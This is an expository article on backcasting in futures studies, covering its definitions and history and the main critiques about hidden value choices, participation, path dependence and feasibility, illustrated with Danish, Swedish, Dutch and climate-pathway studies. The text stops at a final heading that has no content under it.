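# Critiques of backcasting in futures studies: value choices, feasibility and single pathways

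## What backcasting is and what it is meant to show

Backcasting is a planning method in which people choose a desired future and then work back to the steps that would lead to it. Forecasters instead start from present data and estimate what will probably follow. Planners and researchers use backcasting mostly for energy, transport, water, cities and climate policy, where the changes they have in mind take decades and present trends would not produce them. The desired future is called the end point, and it has a date, such as a region that runs on renewable energy alone in 2050. A pathway is the sequence of actions and milestones that would connect the present to the end point.

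The standard definition comes from John Robinson, who worked on energy policy in Canada. In *Futures under glass* (1990), he proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, quote the core of his definition, that backcasting is about "how desirable futures can be attained" rather than which futures are likely. By working back from the end point, the analyst finds out whether that future is physically feasible and what policies it would take. Physical feasibility is a fairly modest finding, since it means only that there would be enough wind, land and fuel to run the energy system in question, and not that a parliament would vote for it.

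*Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) explains that Robinson wanted to indicate the relative feasibility of different energy futures, along with their social, environmental and political implications, rather than produce blueprints. Judging relative feasibility requires comparing several end points. Robinson also allowed for the reverse exercise, in which the analyst starts from a future nobody wants and works out how to avoid it.

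### Three questions about the future

In 2006, Börjeson and colleagues proposed a widely used classification of scenarios based on the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios, such as forecasts, are for users who want to know what will happen. Exploratory scenarios are for those who want to know what can happen, and they describe a set of widely differing plausible futures, whether wanted or not. Normative scenarios are for those who want to know how a given target can be reached. Backcasting belongs to this last category, which also includes other approaches.

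*The Field of Scenarios*, a working paper by Goeminne and Mutombo, describes the subdivisions of this classification. A forecast assumes the most likely development, while a "what-if" scenario assumes a specified event or decision in the near future. Exploratory scenarios may vary only what the user cannot control, such as how much greenhouse gas the oceans will absorb, or also what the user decides. Normative scenarios are divided by how much has to change. A "preserving" scenario meets the target by adjusting the present system, as when an analyst looks for the best mix of technologies and policies to meet an emissions limit. "Transforming" scenarios, which include backcasting, are for cases where the present structure blocks the necessary changes and the target can be met only by a break in the trend.

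An unlikely end point is not in itself a flaw in a backcasting study, since there would be little need for the study if the end point were likely. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) have each developed a version of the method. In their overview of the field, *Consolidating backcasting*, they do not call work backcasting if ordinary planning within current structures could reach the goal.

They also point out that a normative scenario, in Börjeson and colleagues' sense, has to fulfil a goal, but no one has to say that the goal is good. Some studies start from a goal without stating why it is preferable, or for whom.

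Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real studies to be hybrids of these categories, and a backcast nearly always contains some forecasting. Two Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, made this explicit in 2000. In their version, as Quist describes it, the analyst first compares the desired future with the most reliable forecasts and turns to backcasting only if the forecasts fall short of it. They regarded forecasting and backcasting as complementary.

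### From energy policy to everything else

Backcasting grew out of a disagreement with energy forecasters in the 1970s, who extrapolated past trends into rapidly growing consumption and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, assumed instead that future demand depends mainly on current policy decisions. If so, a projection of demand partly describes the policies behind it, and a planner may as well describe a desirable future and ask what measures would bring it about. Lovins called this backwards-looking analysis. He and others envisaged futures that combined low energy demand with renewable sources, and their studies became known as soft energy paths. According to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy in *Integrated Backcasting*, experts in these early studies described the desirable future, and the analysis examined how feasible it was.

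Robinson named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and turned Lovins's principles into a six-step procedure. The word had already appeared in the title of a 1973 *Nature* paper about computer models of the world. From the mid-1980s, researchers applied backcasting to sustainability problems more generally. The Swedish researcher Dreborg gave the fullest account of when it is worth using: the problem is complex and persistent, major change is necessary, dominant trends are part of the problem, markets do not deal with the side effects, and there is enough time for real alternatives to develop. He thought that people's sense of what is possible could itself hinder change, and that a good backcast would widen that sense.

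In the early 1990s the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme involved companies, public bodies and interest groups in backcasting, and researchers in Sweden and Canada also moved towards participation. Participatory backcasting, in which stakeholders or citizens help to choose the end point or the pathway, is now one response to the criticism that backcasting hides value choices. Since about 2010 researchers have increasingly combined backcasting with other methods, including exploratory scenarios, adaptive management, simulation models and games.

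Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with "backcasting" or "back-casting" in the title, abstract or keywords. The count is a rough guide, because a search for the word picks up papers that use it for a single backward-looking step inside another method, and misses papers that start from a desired future but call the approach visioning or roadmapping. The literature is also scattered, with only 21% of the papers in the six main journals. Kishita and colleagues conclude that just calling something a backcasting study is "not very informative". This makes the method hard to criticise as a whole, because an objection that is fair to one backcasting study may not apply to another.

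### The steps

Authors disagree more about the number of steps in backcasting than about their order. Damsø and colleagues compared five procedures and found most of them similar, with the widest differences in the last step. Their own plan for the Region of Zealand, which covers 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark, illustrates the sequence.

Backcasting starts with a goal, a date and a boundary. For Zealand, the goal was an energy supply based entirely on renewable sources from within the region by 2050. The analyst then describes the present system and projects its likely course. Zealand's energy demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, with oil as the largest source, and the researchers projected that it would reach 187 petajoules in 2050 if nobody intervened. In Höjer's version of the method, the analyst asks at this stage whether the goal can be reached without structural change, in which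 case planning is enough.

Damsø and colleagues then estimated that efficiency measures and savings could cut the region's demand in 2050 to 75 petajoules. They ruled out imported biomass because of its effects on land use elsewhere, which left 129 petajoules of local renewable resources. This comparison is a small example of Robinson's feasibility test. The end point is impossible if demand is 187 petajoules. At 75, local resources exceed demand, although losses in converting one form of energy to another use up part of the surplus. The result depends heavily on the savings, which the researchers call key.

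They described the end point in detail only after that, as a full energy balance for 2050. They assigned wind power first, then manure and household waste, and last the sources that leave some choice, such as bioenergy and district heating. The balance showed a surplus of 41.6 petajoules of electricity, which the region could sell to the Copenhagen area. They treated part of the slack as a safety margin, since a future planner could give up some efficiency for flexibility if something went wrong.

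The analyst works back from the end point to the present. In Quist's participatory version, this means asking what has to change, how, and who has to do it. The answers become a pathway with milestones, and the researchers assess its costs and its environmental and social effects, sometimes with stakeholders present. The procedures differ most in the last step, follow-up. Quist makes implementation a separate step, Höjer treats the image of the future as the main product, and others end with a strategy or a policy proposal. In Zealand, the question of who would act was pressing because the region had no significant formal authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have had to carry out the plan, and an energy balance cannot show that they would.

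### Goal-oriented and path-oriented studies

Backcasting studies differ enough in emphasis that Kishita and colleagues distinguish two types. In a goal-oriented study, researchers ask what a future that meets the goal would look like. They may want to show how much would have to change, or to give a group of people a shared picture to work towards. In a path-oriented study, researchers ask how to reach the end point and with which technologies, policies and other measures. They may be testing whether an end point someone else has chosen is feasible. Many projects do some of both.

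Kishita and colleagues class one Japanese project as path-oriented and another as goal-oriented. In the path-oriented project, researchers took an 80% cut in national carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 as given and used a simulation to trace technologically feasible trajectories towards it, with their emissions and costs. No stakeholders took part. In the goal-oriented project, citizens of one municipality met in workshops to imagine their city in 2050 with emissions 75% lower. The results were stories and illustrations, backed by spreadsheet calculations.

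The criticisms of backcasting apply differently to goal-oriented and path-oriented studies. A goal-oriented study is most open to criticism over values, because its main product is an end point that somebody had to choose. Critics can also object that the end point may be unreachable, but the charge of prescribing one fragile route makes little sense if the study prescribes no route. In a path-oriented study, a government or treaty may have set the contested goal, but everything the study says about sequence and timing can be challenged on the grounds of path dependence (earlier decisions and investments make some later options easier and others harder or impossible) and events that nobody planned for.

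### What a 63% cut requires

A Swedish study of transport illustrates the limits of goal-oriented backcasting. Jonas Åkerman, Mattias Höjer and Hampus Berg Mårtensson, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, set a goal of cutting transport's greenhouse gas emissions to 63% below 2018 levels by 2035. They built an image of a future transport system that meets this goal and compared it with one in which present trends continue and road and air traffic grow. They did this without stakeholders and with a good deal of calculation.

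The researchers counted the emissions that Swedes' consumption causes through transport, including flights and the production abroad of vehicles and infrastructure materials. According to Mistra SAMS's *Sustainable Accessibility and Mobility Services* (2024), the final report of the research programme behind the study, this made the total 130% higher than the direct emissions from domestic transport, on which Sweden's official 2030 target is based. The decision about what to count therefore settled a good part of the result before anyone described what 2035 might look like.

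In the image that meets the goal, air travel falls by 45%. The researchers think better rail services, digital meetings and suitable pricing could achieve this. Organising work more flexibly could cut daily commuting by car by 30% with the present mix of jobs, and that alone would cut the total distance driven by 13%. Vehicles and infrastructure would also have to be used more fully. These figures come from the researchers' own summary; KTH's *Publications by Mattias Höjer* still listed the full study as a manuscript in August 2026.

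A simple calculation, which is not part of the Swedish study, illustrates how fast emissions would have to fall to meet the goal. A cut of 63% leaves 37% of the original emissions after 17 years. If emissions fall by the same proportion *r* every year, then (1 − *r*)¹⁷ = 0.37, and *r* is about 5.7%. At the halfway point, in mid-2026, emissions would be √0.37, or about 61%, of their 2018 level. If they instead stayed flat until then, they would have to fall by about 11% a year over the remaining eight and a half years.

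All of this shows what must happen if the goal is to be met, but not that it can happen. Whether it can depends on things like how long cars last. Mistra SAMS gives a typical life of more than 15 years, so a petrol car sold in 2020 may well still be on the road in 2035. In *Where are we heading, and where do we want to go?*, a doctoral thesis on scenarios of this kind, Berg Mårtensson (2025) names the slow turnover of the car fleet and the limited supply of raw material for biofuels among the reasons why technology alone will not be enough. Traffic by car, plane and lorry would have to shrink so much that he calls it a major break in trends.

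Researchers disagree about the value of such a result. Critics say that the important decisions were made in choosing the end point, that nobody has shown it to be reachable, and that a plan built on it will fail when conditions change. Defenders answer that critics misunderstand the method's purpose, which is to show what a goal would require and to loosen people's assumptions about what is possible, not to predict the future or provide a blueprint. Other researchers accept much of the criticism but still work from a desired future, combining backcasting with methods designed for uncertainty.

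## Whose goals a backcast serves

Writers on backcasting accept that an end point reflects somebody's values. Critics object that a finished study can make those values hard to see, because they appear only as a percentage, a system boundary or a list of workshop participants. Values enter when people choose the end point, set a target, decide what counts towards it and choose whom to invite. They also enter along the pathway, where a step that benefits one group may harm another.

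### How a target comes to look technical

A Dutch transport study shows how this happens. In the 1990s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a project in which researchers from several countries asked what transport would look like if its emissions fell by 80–90%. *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) describes the Dutch part, which took 2030 as its date. Few people would object to the goal of "environmentally sustainable" transport, which would meet people's need for access without endangering public health or ecosystems.

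The numbers are more contestable. Pollution typically exceeded critical levels by a factor of at least two to five, and the project concluded that cuts of 50–90% would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Pollution at *k* times the limit has to fall by 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% when *k* is 2 and 80% when *k* is 5, but the limit itself depends on how much risk people ought to put up with. The project's carbon dioxide target was a cut in emissions of 50% worldwide and 80% in OECD countries, compared with 1990. Climate science can inform the global figure, but how much more the rich countries should do than the poor ones is a question of fairness.

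All the criteria were environmental. The Kyoto target at the time was a cut of only 6%, which Geurs and van Wee describe as a compromise between environmental and economic consequences. They set their project's target without such a compromise and considered social and economic effects later, in the impact assessment. If they had also required that no household spend more than a certain share of its income on travel, they might have arrived at a different vision of 2030. They also assumed that every other sector would make the same percentage cuts as transport, which is a judgment about who should bear the burden.

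The paper lists these starting points, but a reader who sees only "80% by 2030" has to look for them.

The word "sustainable" also leaves the size of the target open. Quist mentions proposals to improve environmental efficiency by a factor of 4, 10 or 20. The factor of 4 comes from doubling wealth while halving the environmental burden (2 × 2). With the same doubling of wealth, a factor of 10 would cut the burden to a fifth of its present level, and a factor of 20 would cut it to a tenth. The comparison is rough because the proposals do not all measure quite the same thing. Still, a backcaster could call any of these targets sustainable, and the pathways to them would look very different.

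In the Dutch study, people could live quite differently and still meet the same target. The researchers built one scenario from technology alone, one from changes in mobility alone and one that combined the two, and all three met the criteria. They considered the combination the most plausible. In it, car use is half what it would be if present trends continued, and air travel is about 75% lower. They ruled out using carbon-neutral fuels in cars on a large scale because of the cost, so meeting the criteria depended partly on less travel instead.

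Geurs and van Wee's main policy instrument was a free yearly carbon budget for every inhabitant, who could sell what they did not use. It would cover about 8,000 kilometres in an efficient hybrid car but only 1,400 in a conventional one. Fuel costs would rise by about 9% for people on low incomes and more than double for those on high incomes. Geurs and van Wee count this in the scheme's favour, and they are probably right about income. But an equal allowance per head reflects only one principle of justice. Somebody who lives a long way from work might prefer an allowance based on need, especially as the scenario also includes fiscal incentives for moving closer to work.

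The researchers made these judgements, drawing on brainstorming sessions with Dutch experts and advice from experts in the other countries and at the OECD. The critics' charge is strongest here, because a small group of specialists decided what to protect, how much to protect it and who would travel less, and most of those decisions appeared as assumptions in a calculation.

### Two meanings of "normative"

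Defenders often reply that backcasting is openly normative. Quist writes of its "explicit normative nature", and Kok et al. (2011), who used it in the SCENES water workshops, call backcasting scenarios inherently normative. But "normative" has two meanings, and people on both sides slip between them.

A normative scenario in Börjeson and colleagues' sense produces a conditional statement, such as "if emissions are to fall by 80%, these things have to change." Someone who thinks the goal is foolish can still check the statement and agree with it. Roy Amara's older scheme, published in 1981, distinguishes probable, possible and preferable futures. As Kishita and colleagues explain, calling a future preferable requires valuing the goal, and that takes an argument about why the goal is good and for whom.

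A critic who says "you have imposed your values" and a researcher who answers "we only worked out what the target requires" may both be describing the same report accurately. The researcher's answer holds as long as the report makes only conditional claims. It gets weaker once the researcher calls the end point desirable or uses the report to persuade people. The Swedish study of a 63% cut in transport emissions is a mild case. It is a calculation, but Kishita and colleagues record that its makers also hoped to change the mindset of transport planners and decision makers, and that it produced policy advice. A calculation can be used to persuade, but someone then has to defend the goal it starts from.

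Kishita and colleagues accept studies as backcasting even if they never specify for whom the goal is preferable, so a study can be called backcasting without anyone having argued for its end point. Their guide to designing a study has 14 items, which cover the goal, the partners, the target groups and participants' influence. One item mentions the consequences of reaching the goal, but none addresses who would be better or worse off as a result.

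### The defence: forecasts have values too

In *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making* (1989), the philosopher Hooker argued that planning from forecasts also involves value choices. He estimated that Ontario's road system implicitly valued a human life at around $300,000. He derived the figure from the way people trade safety against time and money, and from the thickness of car doors, the width of roads and the number of police on patrol. Planners who use forecasts to extend such a system year by year also extend its values, while believing that they are only making it more efficient.

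On this view, backcasting makes values explicit, because anyone comparing possible futures has to ask what makes one better than another. Hooker wanted planners to find every point in the energy system where a designer has a choice and write down the values that bear on it. He called the result a normative blueprint and expected a pluralistic society to have many rival ones.

This is a good argument against treating forecasts as neutral, but it supports backcasting only when a study is done as Hooker describes, with several futures and a record of the values behind each. He also saw that openness about values can be awkward. Most Canadians seem to accept the number of deaths on their roads, he observed, but might not be happy to see that acceptance written into law.

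Karl Dreborg defended backcasting in 1996 by appealing to its purpose. In the comparison that Geurs and van Wee adapt from him, forecasting belongs to the "context of justification", where researchers must show that their results are valid, while backcasting belongs mainly to the "context of discovery", where people look for ideas. Backcasting concerns the scope of human choice and should leave decision makers free to act. This defence answers critics who want proof that the end point will come about, but it does less to answer the criticism about values, since whoever runs the search also decides which ideas are worth working out in detail.

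Höjer and Mattsson added in 2000 that forecasts can help bring about the problems they project. In the usual example, planners use forecasts of car ownership to decide how much road to build, and the new roads make driving easier. Mayerthaler, Frey and Leth write in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Level of Motorization* that car ownership kept overshooting the forecasts, so people came to treat its growth as a "law of nature" and forecasters revised their figures upwards. More recently the trend seems to have reversed. This history fits Höjer and Mattsson's argument, but it would also fit if forecasters had simply underestimated how many people would want and could afford a car.

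Backcasts are also meant to influence the future. The American Philosophical Association's introduction *Backcasting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. Defenders see this as the method's attraction, but it also makes it more important to know who chose the scenario.

### Participation as a remedy

If experts are choosing for everyone else, the obvious remedy is to let other people choose. Quist also gives practical reasons for involving stakeholders, who have interests at stake and hold knowledge and resources that the changes will need. The reason based on resources tends to favour people who already have them. A grid company can carry out a plan or block it, while a tenant can do neither, however much the plan affects their heating bill.

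Backcasting projects have varied considerably in whom they invite. Wilson and colleagues compared four projects. COOL, a Dutch project on climate change, brought in government, business, civil society and environmental groups. The Dutch Sustainable Technology Development programme had a similar mix, plus research bodies. SusHouse, a European project on sustainable households, worked with stakeholders from outside government. The Georgia Basin Futures Project had a strand on policy for the region around Vancouver, and its participants were all from government. That was sensible for a project meant to produce policies, but such a group has a weak claim to represent the region.

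Organisers also set the agenda. Wilson and colleagues observe that organisers typically fix the scope, timescale and physical scale in advance and leave participants free within those limits. COOL started from an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, which presumably left little room for participants who thought this was too much or that something else mattered more. In the Japanese municipal project, the framing of the problem and the analysis of the present situation came before the citizens' workshops.

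Robinson came to see this as a problem with his own earlier method. In 2003 he described a second generation of backcasting, in which the desired future emerges from discussion with participants instead of being settled before the analysis begins. In the Georgia Basin project, for example, participants made choices that reflected their values, a computer model projected the consequences, and participants could then revise their choices. Somebody who wanted both cheap housing and untouched farmland could see how much of one they would lose by choosing more of the other. This improves on a target set by experts, because people often do not know how much they want something until they see what they would have to give up. Yet the model's builders had chosen the environmental, economic and social indicators, and participants could hardly trade off something those indicators left out.

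For these reasons, calling a study "participatory" gives little information about who had power in it. Kishita and colleagues suggest that researchers also report how much influence participants had. They point to American planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and to a simpler three-level scale that Quist derived from it. People who can reject the target are much higher on the ladder than people who comment on a finished vision, though both groups have taken part.

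In *Participative backcasting*, Carlsson-Kanyama, Dreborg and colleagues (2008) held workshops on household consumption in a sustainable city with local stakeholders in five European cities, partly because earlier backcasting exercises had mainly involved experts. Participants produced ideas and voted on them, and the researchers did further work between sessions. Ratings were highest for the quality of the process and lower for confidence in the quality of the outcomes. The researchers concluded that future organisers should try harder to recruit people with varied backgrounds and find better ways to free participants' minds when asking them to imagine the future.

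Much the same ideas were popular across the cities: local and organic food, greener surroundings, better public transport, more room for walking and cycling, and a change in values. Carlsson-Kanyama and colleagues take this as a sign that there is a common set of popular ideas in the EU. They may be right, but their remark about recruitment suggests another explanation, that people who give up their time to discuss sustainable consumption are alike in every city. A vote among these people cannot show which explanation is correct. Counting votes also leaves out what the minority would lose, such as a shopkeeper's income from customers who arrive by car.

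Dissent has a better chance if the organisers keep more than one end point. COOL worked with two images of the future, one built around market dynamics and the other around social adaptability. A Dutch project on sustainable food, which Kishita and colleagues also describe, produced three visions and assessed them for their economic effects, environmental gains and appeal to consumers. Wilson and colleagues propose using a technique from decision analysis at the next stage, when participants have to turn a vision into policy. Participants state their objectives, separate those they want for their own sake from those that are only means, and judge every option against the list, which makes the conflicts explicit. But decision analysts usually have a single decision maker in mind, and when people in a region disagree, somebody still has to decide how much each objective counts.

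### Unequal influence over the future

Better workshops do not help people who were unlikely to be invited. Backcasting research comes from a fairly small part of the world, though many of its end points concern climate and resource use, which affect everybody. Kishita and colleagues found that Sweden, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom publish the most papers on backcasting, and that few countries in the Global South appear on their map.

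In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) reviewed 118 publications and asked researchers who hope to transform society to pay attention to colonial legacies and people's unequal chances to influence the future. They are sympathetic critics who use backcasting themselves, and they acknowledge that their categories reflect their position as researchers based in Europe. They also ask backcasters to think harder about the role and position of the people who are supposed to bring about the change. Josefin Wangel had already found that studies often leave these people implicit.

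Saglietti and colleagues suggest combining backcasting with prefiguration, the practice, common in social movements, of organising now in the way one would like society to be organised later. A group that wants a more equal city would begin by running its own planning on equal terms. The appeal for the argument about values is that the promise of a fair end point could no longer excuse a process that shut people out. So far, though, the proposal is a framework drawn from the literature, which they hope others will try out. A movement that lives by its own ideals can also be as unrepresentative as a panel of experts.

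People who agree that society must change may still want very different futures. *Exploring desirable futures in the shell of the present* (Saglietti, 2025) compares the EU's mission for climate-neutral cities with the Transition Towns, a network of community projects. The EU mission uses the metaphor of a moonshot and relies on large-scale projects, while Transition Towns speak of a community in harmony and work on local regeneration. Either vision could be the end point of a backcast. A planner who picks one favours a particular view of how people should live and who should be in charge, even if both would cut emissions by the same amount.

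Visioning is close to backcasting, and Nalau and Cobb reviewed its use in climate adaptation in 2022. Guidelines from Utrecht University's *Visioning and societal transformation* (2025) treat a vision as a whole process, including how the organisers frame it, who is involved and when. Timing deserves more attention than it usually gets in backcasting. People who join after the target is fixed can improve the pathway, and perhaps share its burdens more fairly, but they are still working towards a goal that others chose.

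## Whether the desired future can be reached

A fairly chosen end point may still be impossible to reach. Critics think backcasting makes this easy to overlook because the analyst begins by assuming success. Each step is included because it is required to reach the end point, so a milestone such as "all new cars are electric by 2030" can be mistaken for a finding.

Robinson meant backcasting to test feasibility, so the criticism applies more to common practice than to the original idea. But "feasible" has several meanings, and an analyst can show that a future is physically possible, which is the easiest test, without settling whether it is feasible in the other senses.

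### Kinds of feasibility

An imaginary city wants to replace its gas boilers with electric heat pumps by 2050. The plan is physically feasible if the pumps can keep the houses warm and there is enough electricity on the coldest evening of the year. It is economically feasible if households, landlords or taxpayers can bear the cost. It is politically feasible if enough people with power over the decision will support it, including after the next election. It is institutionally feasible if the city has the capacity to carry it out, which includes issuing permits, training installers and checking their work. A city may have a council majority for heat pumps but no office able to run the programme.

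The Zealand plan had a comfortable physical margin, but more wind would not have given the region the authority it lacked over energy planning.

Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, make a similar point about the whole world. Keeping warming below 1.5°C is technically possible, they write, but its political feasibility depends on which actions are needed, when and where, and who must carry them out. They propose comparing the cost of each action with the capacity of the people and institutions that would bear it. On this view, closing coal mines could be feasible in a rich country with few miners but not in a poor one with many. Jewell and Cherp's *The feasibility of climate action* (2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions", but people can still disagree about which assumptions are realistic.

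Brutschin and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, tried to make that argument more orderly with 24 indicators, each with a threshold taken from the literature or from data. According to IIASA, an Austrian research institute, a scenario's rate of change raises low concern if the literature documents a comparable rate, medium concern if one could plausibly extrapolate to it, and high concern if it is unprecedented and speculative. Brutschin and colleagues found that institutional constraints, which scenarios often leave out, were a main source of concern. They also found that cutting emissions early was more disruptive, but that postponing the cuts led to greater and more persistent concerns later in the century.

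Institutional limits can greatly reduce the estimated chance of reaching a target. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, compared results from several climate-economy models. The most ambitious pathways had around a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. The researchers then added limits on feasibility, above all on how effectively governments can implement policies. With those limits, the maximum chance was 10–50%, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's summary of the study. That range is too wide to plan with, but it suggests that a pathway can look much more achievable when the analyst assumes capable governments everywhere.

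### How the past narrows the choices

Path dependence is one reason a physically possible future may be out of reach. In the imaginary city, it begins with pipes and boilers that last for decades. Suppose that gas heating costs a household €1,000 a year to run, and that a heat pump costs €1,300 a year including its purchase. If the household also had to pay for a new boiler and pipes, gas would cost €1,500 a year. The heat pump would therefore be cheaper in a new town, but gas is still cheaper in the imaginary city because its boilers and pipes are already paid for.

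Gas heating gets cheaper as more people use it. Manufacturers improve their boilers, plumbers learn to repair them, and many customers share the cost of the network. Heat pumps remain expensive partly because few people buy them.

Rules and interests also form around the gas system. Building codes are written for boilers, colleges train gas fitters, and the network company, its workers and anyone who has just bought a boiler have reasons to resist a change. Quist describes how institutions emerge gradually from existing practices, then support those practices and constrain others. Once this has happened, heat pumps may meet resistance even if they are cheap.

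A backcaster can reason correctly from 2050 and still miss obstacles in the present. If a city wants no gas boilers in use by 2050 and boilers last 15 years, the last sale must come by 2035, so the city needs a ban by then and enough trained installers before the ban. The backcaster could work this out without learning that the city is about to renew its gas pipes, with a loan that gas customers will be repaying for 40 years. Working back from the goal shows what each stage needs from the one before, but someone also has to look forward from the present to see whether today's decisions will keep those stages possible.

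Backcasters can list the loans, contracts and people who would lose from a change, and some begin with a projection of present trends. But a projection of energy demand, like Zealand's, doesn't include such a list. Path dependence can also help a planner. Early sales of heat pumps lower the price and create firms that want to sell more, so a backcaster who understands this might put subsidies early in the pathway.

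### Who is supposed to make the change

In a 2011 review of backcasting studies for sustainable development, Josefin Wangel looked in each study for what would change, how it would change and who would change it. Researchers wrote most about what would change, and often only implied how it would happen and who would do it.

Such a gap tends to leave existing social structures in place by default. If a scenario for 2050 describes new vehicles and fuels but omits land ownership, taxes and the powers of city government, a reader will probably assume today's arrangements. The researchers may never have defended those arrangements, or even noticed the assumption. They have also left the change to present institutions, which may have helped to prevent it. In a goal-oriented study, researchers can reasonably answer that politicians should decide such things, but a pathway still needs people to carry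 it out.

*Governing the transition to low-carbon futures* (Söderholm, Hildingsson and colleagues, 2011) found something similar in 20 scenario studies relevant to long-term climate goals. The studies mostly examined the effects of well-defined, uniform policy instruments, and fewer considered the role of institutional change. A modeller can enter a carbon tax as a number, but it is much harder to represent a parliament that repeals the tax three years later. Söderholm and colleagues wanted researchers to combine qualitative and quantitative scenarios more closely. Their review and Wangel's are both 15 years old and may not apply to recent work, although Brutschin and colleagues still reported the neglect of institutions in 2021.

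### Required and historical rates of change

Analysts can also test a pathway by comparing its speed with past rates of growth. Those rates already include the effects of protests, budgets and incompetence, so analysts do not have to model each of them. Jewell argues in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* (2026) that the scenarios behind climate policy let technologies expand at whatever speed is needed to meet the goal.

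The rates of decline in scenarios can also be compared with historical ones. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, collected 147 episodes and policy pledges of fossil fuel decline between 1960 and 2018, and analysed the 43 in larger energy systems most relevant to climate scenarios. In half of the scenarios compatible with 1.5°C, coal use in Asia fell faster than in any of these 43 cases.

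The most detailed recent comparison is about carbon capture and storage, which separates carbon dioxide from exhaust gases and stores it underground. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) tested 641 pathways from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C. Its estimates for the years to 2030 start from the projects that companies had announced. Historically, 88% of planned capacity was never built. The paper's upper limit assumes a lower failure rate of 45%, that of early American nuclear plants, and that plans would double by 2025 to roughly 0.6 billion tonnes a year. Adding the 0.04 billion tonnes already operating gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.37 billion tonnes a year in 2030. That is enough for the median 2°C pathway, which needs 0.3 billion tonnes, but not for the median 1.5°C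 pathway, which needs 0.9 billion.

The researchers based their limit for the 2030s on the growth of nuclear, wind and solar power at a similar stage. If capacity grew by 28% a year, as nuclear power once did, it would multiply almost twelvefold in a decade and reach 4.3 billion tonnes. This is more than the median pathway needs for either temperature goal, but in 76% of the 1.5°C pathways, capacity had already grown unrealistically fast by 2030. For the years after 2040, the researchers compared the largest yearly additions with those of nuclear power at its peak. Only 10% of the pathways met the limits in all three periods. The share was 14% for the 2°C pathways and 4% for the 1.5°C pathways.

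The result depends on which technology carbon capture is compared with. When Kazlou and colleagues assumed that no project would fail and that carbon capture would grow as fast as equipment for removing sulphur from power station smoke, about half of the pathways passed. They consider these assumptions highly unrealistic. They think even nuclear power may be a generous comparison, because it grew during the oil crises of the 1970s and no energy crisis is driving carbon capture.

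A pathway that fails such a test may still have a reachable end point. In the strictest group of 1.5°C pathways, the only one that passed had low energy demand and no carbon capture. A backcaster could keep the goal and take that route, but someone should then check whether energy demand has ever fallen that quickly.

Modellers have started to use these limits. In *Feasibility Concern: Carbon Capture and Storage*, the IAM Consortium flags scenarios that exceed Kazlou and colleagues' figure for 2040. For 2035, it assumes a constant growth rate and interpolates a limit of √(370 × 4,300), or about 1,300 million tonnes.

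The prospects are better for wind and solar power. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) used the record of both technologies in more than 200 countries and simulated 13,000 worlds to learn how growth in the first countries to adopt them relates to global growth. In their middle projection, onshore wind supplies about 26% of the world's electricity in 2050 and solar panels 21%, similar to many 2°C pathways. The more ambitious 1.5°C pathways are above the 95th percentile of the projections in the early 2030s, particularly for solar.

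These climate pathways are closely related to backcasting but are not typical examples of it. Most come from integrated assessment models, which calculate the cheapest way to meet a given climate goal. They are therefore goal-driven, and Kishita and colleagues count a Japanese simulation of an 80% emissions cut as backcasting. But a search for the cheapest mix of technologies often fits Börjeson and colleagues' "preserving" category better than their "transforming" one. The findings matter most for backcasters who take growth rates from such models or make similar assumptions themselves, and have little bearing on a citizens' workshop that produces stories about 2050.

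### When the answer is no

Defenders reply that a path-oriented study does not assume the goal is reachable, since its purpose is to find out whether it is. This reply is convincing only if such studies sometimes find that the goal is unreachable, as happened in a workshop about Lake Peipsi in Estonia.

van Vliet and Kok (2013), in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies*, report it as one of ten cases from the European water project SCENES. Under the project's procedure, participants agreed on an end point for 2050. They listed obstacles and opportunities in small groups, set milestones back to the present, and looked for actions that would overcome the obstacles. At Peipsi the aim was to stabilise the human-caused build-up of nutrients in the lake, which feeds algae, and to bring average total phosphorus below 0.04 milligrams per litre. The participants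 could not find a way to do it.

This is evidence that the goal was out of reach, but not proof. SCENES workshops lasted a day or two and brought together about 15–20 people, many from the water sector. Someone with more time and a good model of the lake might have found a way to reach it, or might have found that phosphorus already in the sediment would keep the level high whatever farmers did. Van Vliet and Kok call the end point too ambitious, which could mean that either the chemistry or the politics put it out of reach.

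Nobody seems to have counted how often published backcasting studies reach a negative answer. Van Vliet and Kok single out only Peipsi, among their ten cases, as having reached one. The Zealand plan and all three scenarios in the Dutch transport study met their targets on paper, but these examples are too few to give a rate. Negative answers are probably rare in print, because an analyst whose sums do not work can assume larger savings or add another technology until they do. A computer model that finds no solution also produces no pathway, so a database of pathways contains only the successes. The Peipsi workshop shows that backcasting can expose an unreachable goal, but readers of a favourable study still need to know what the researchers would have accepted as failure.

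### Whether precedent is a fair test

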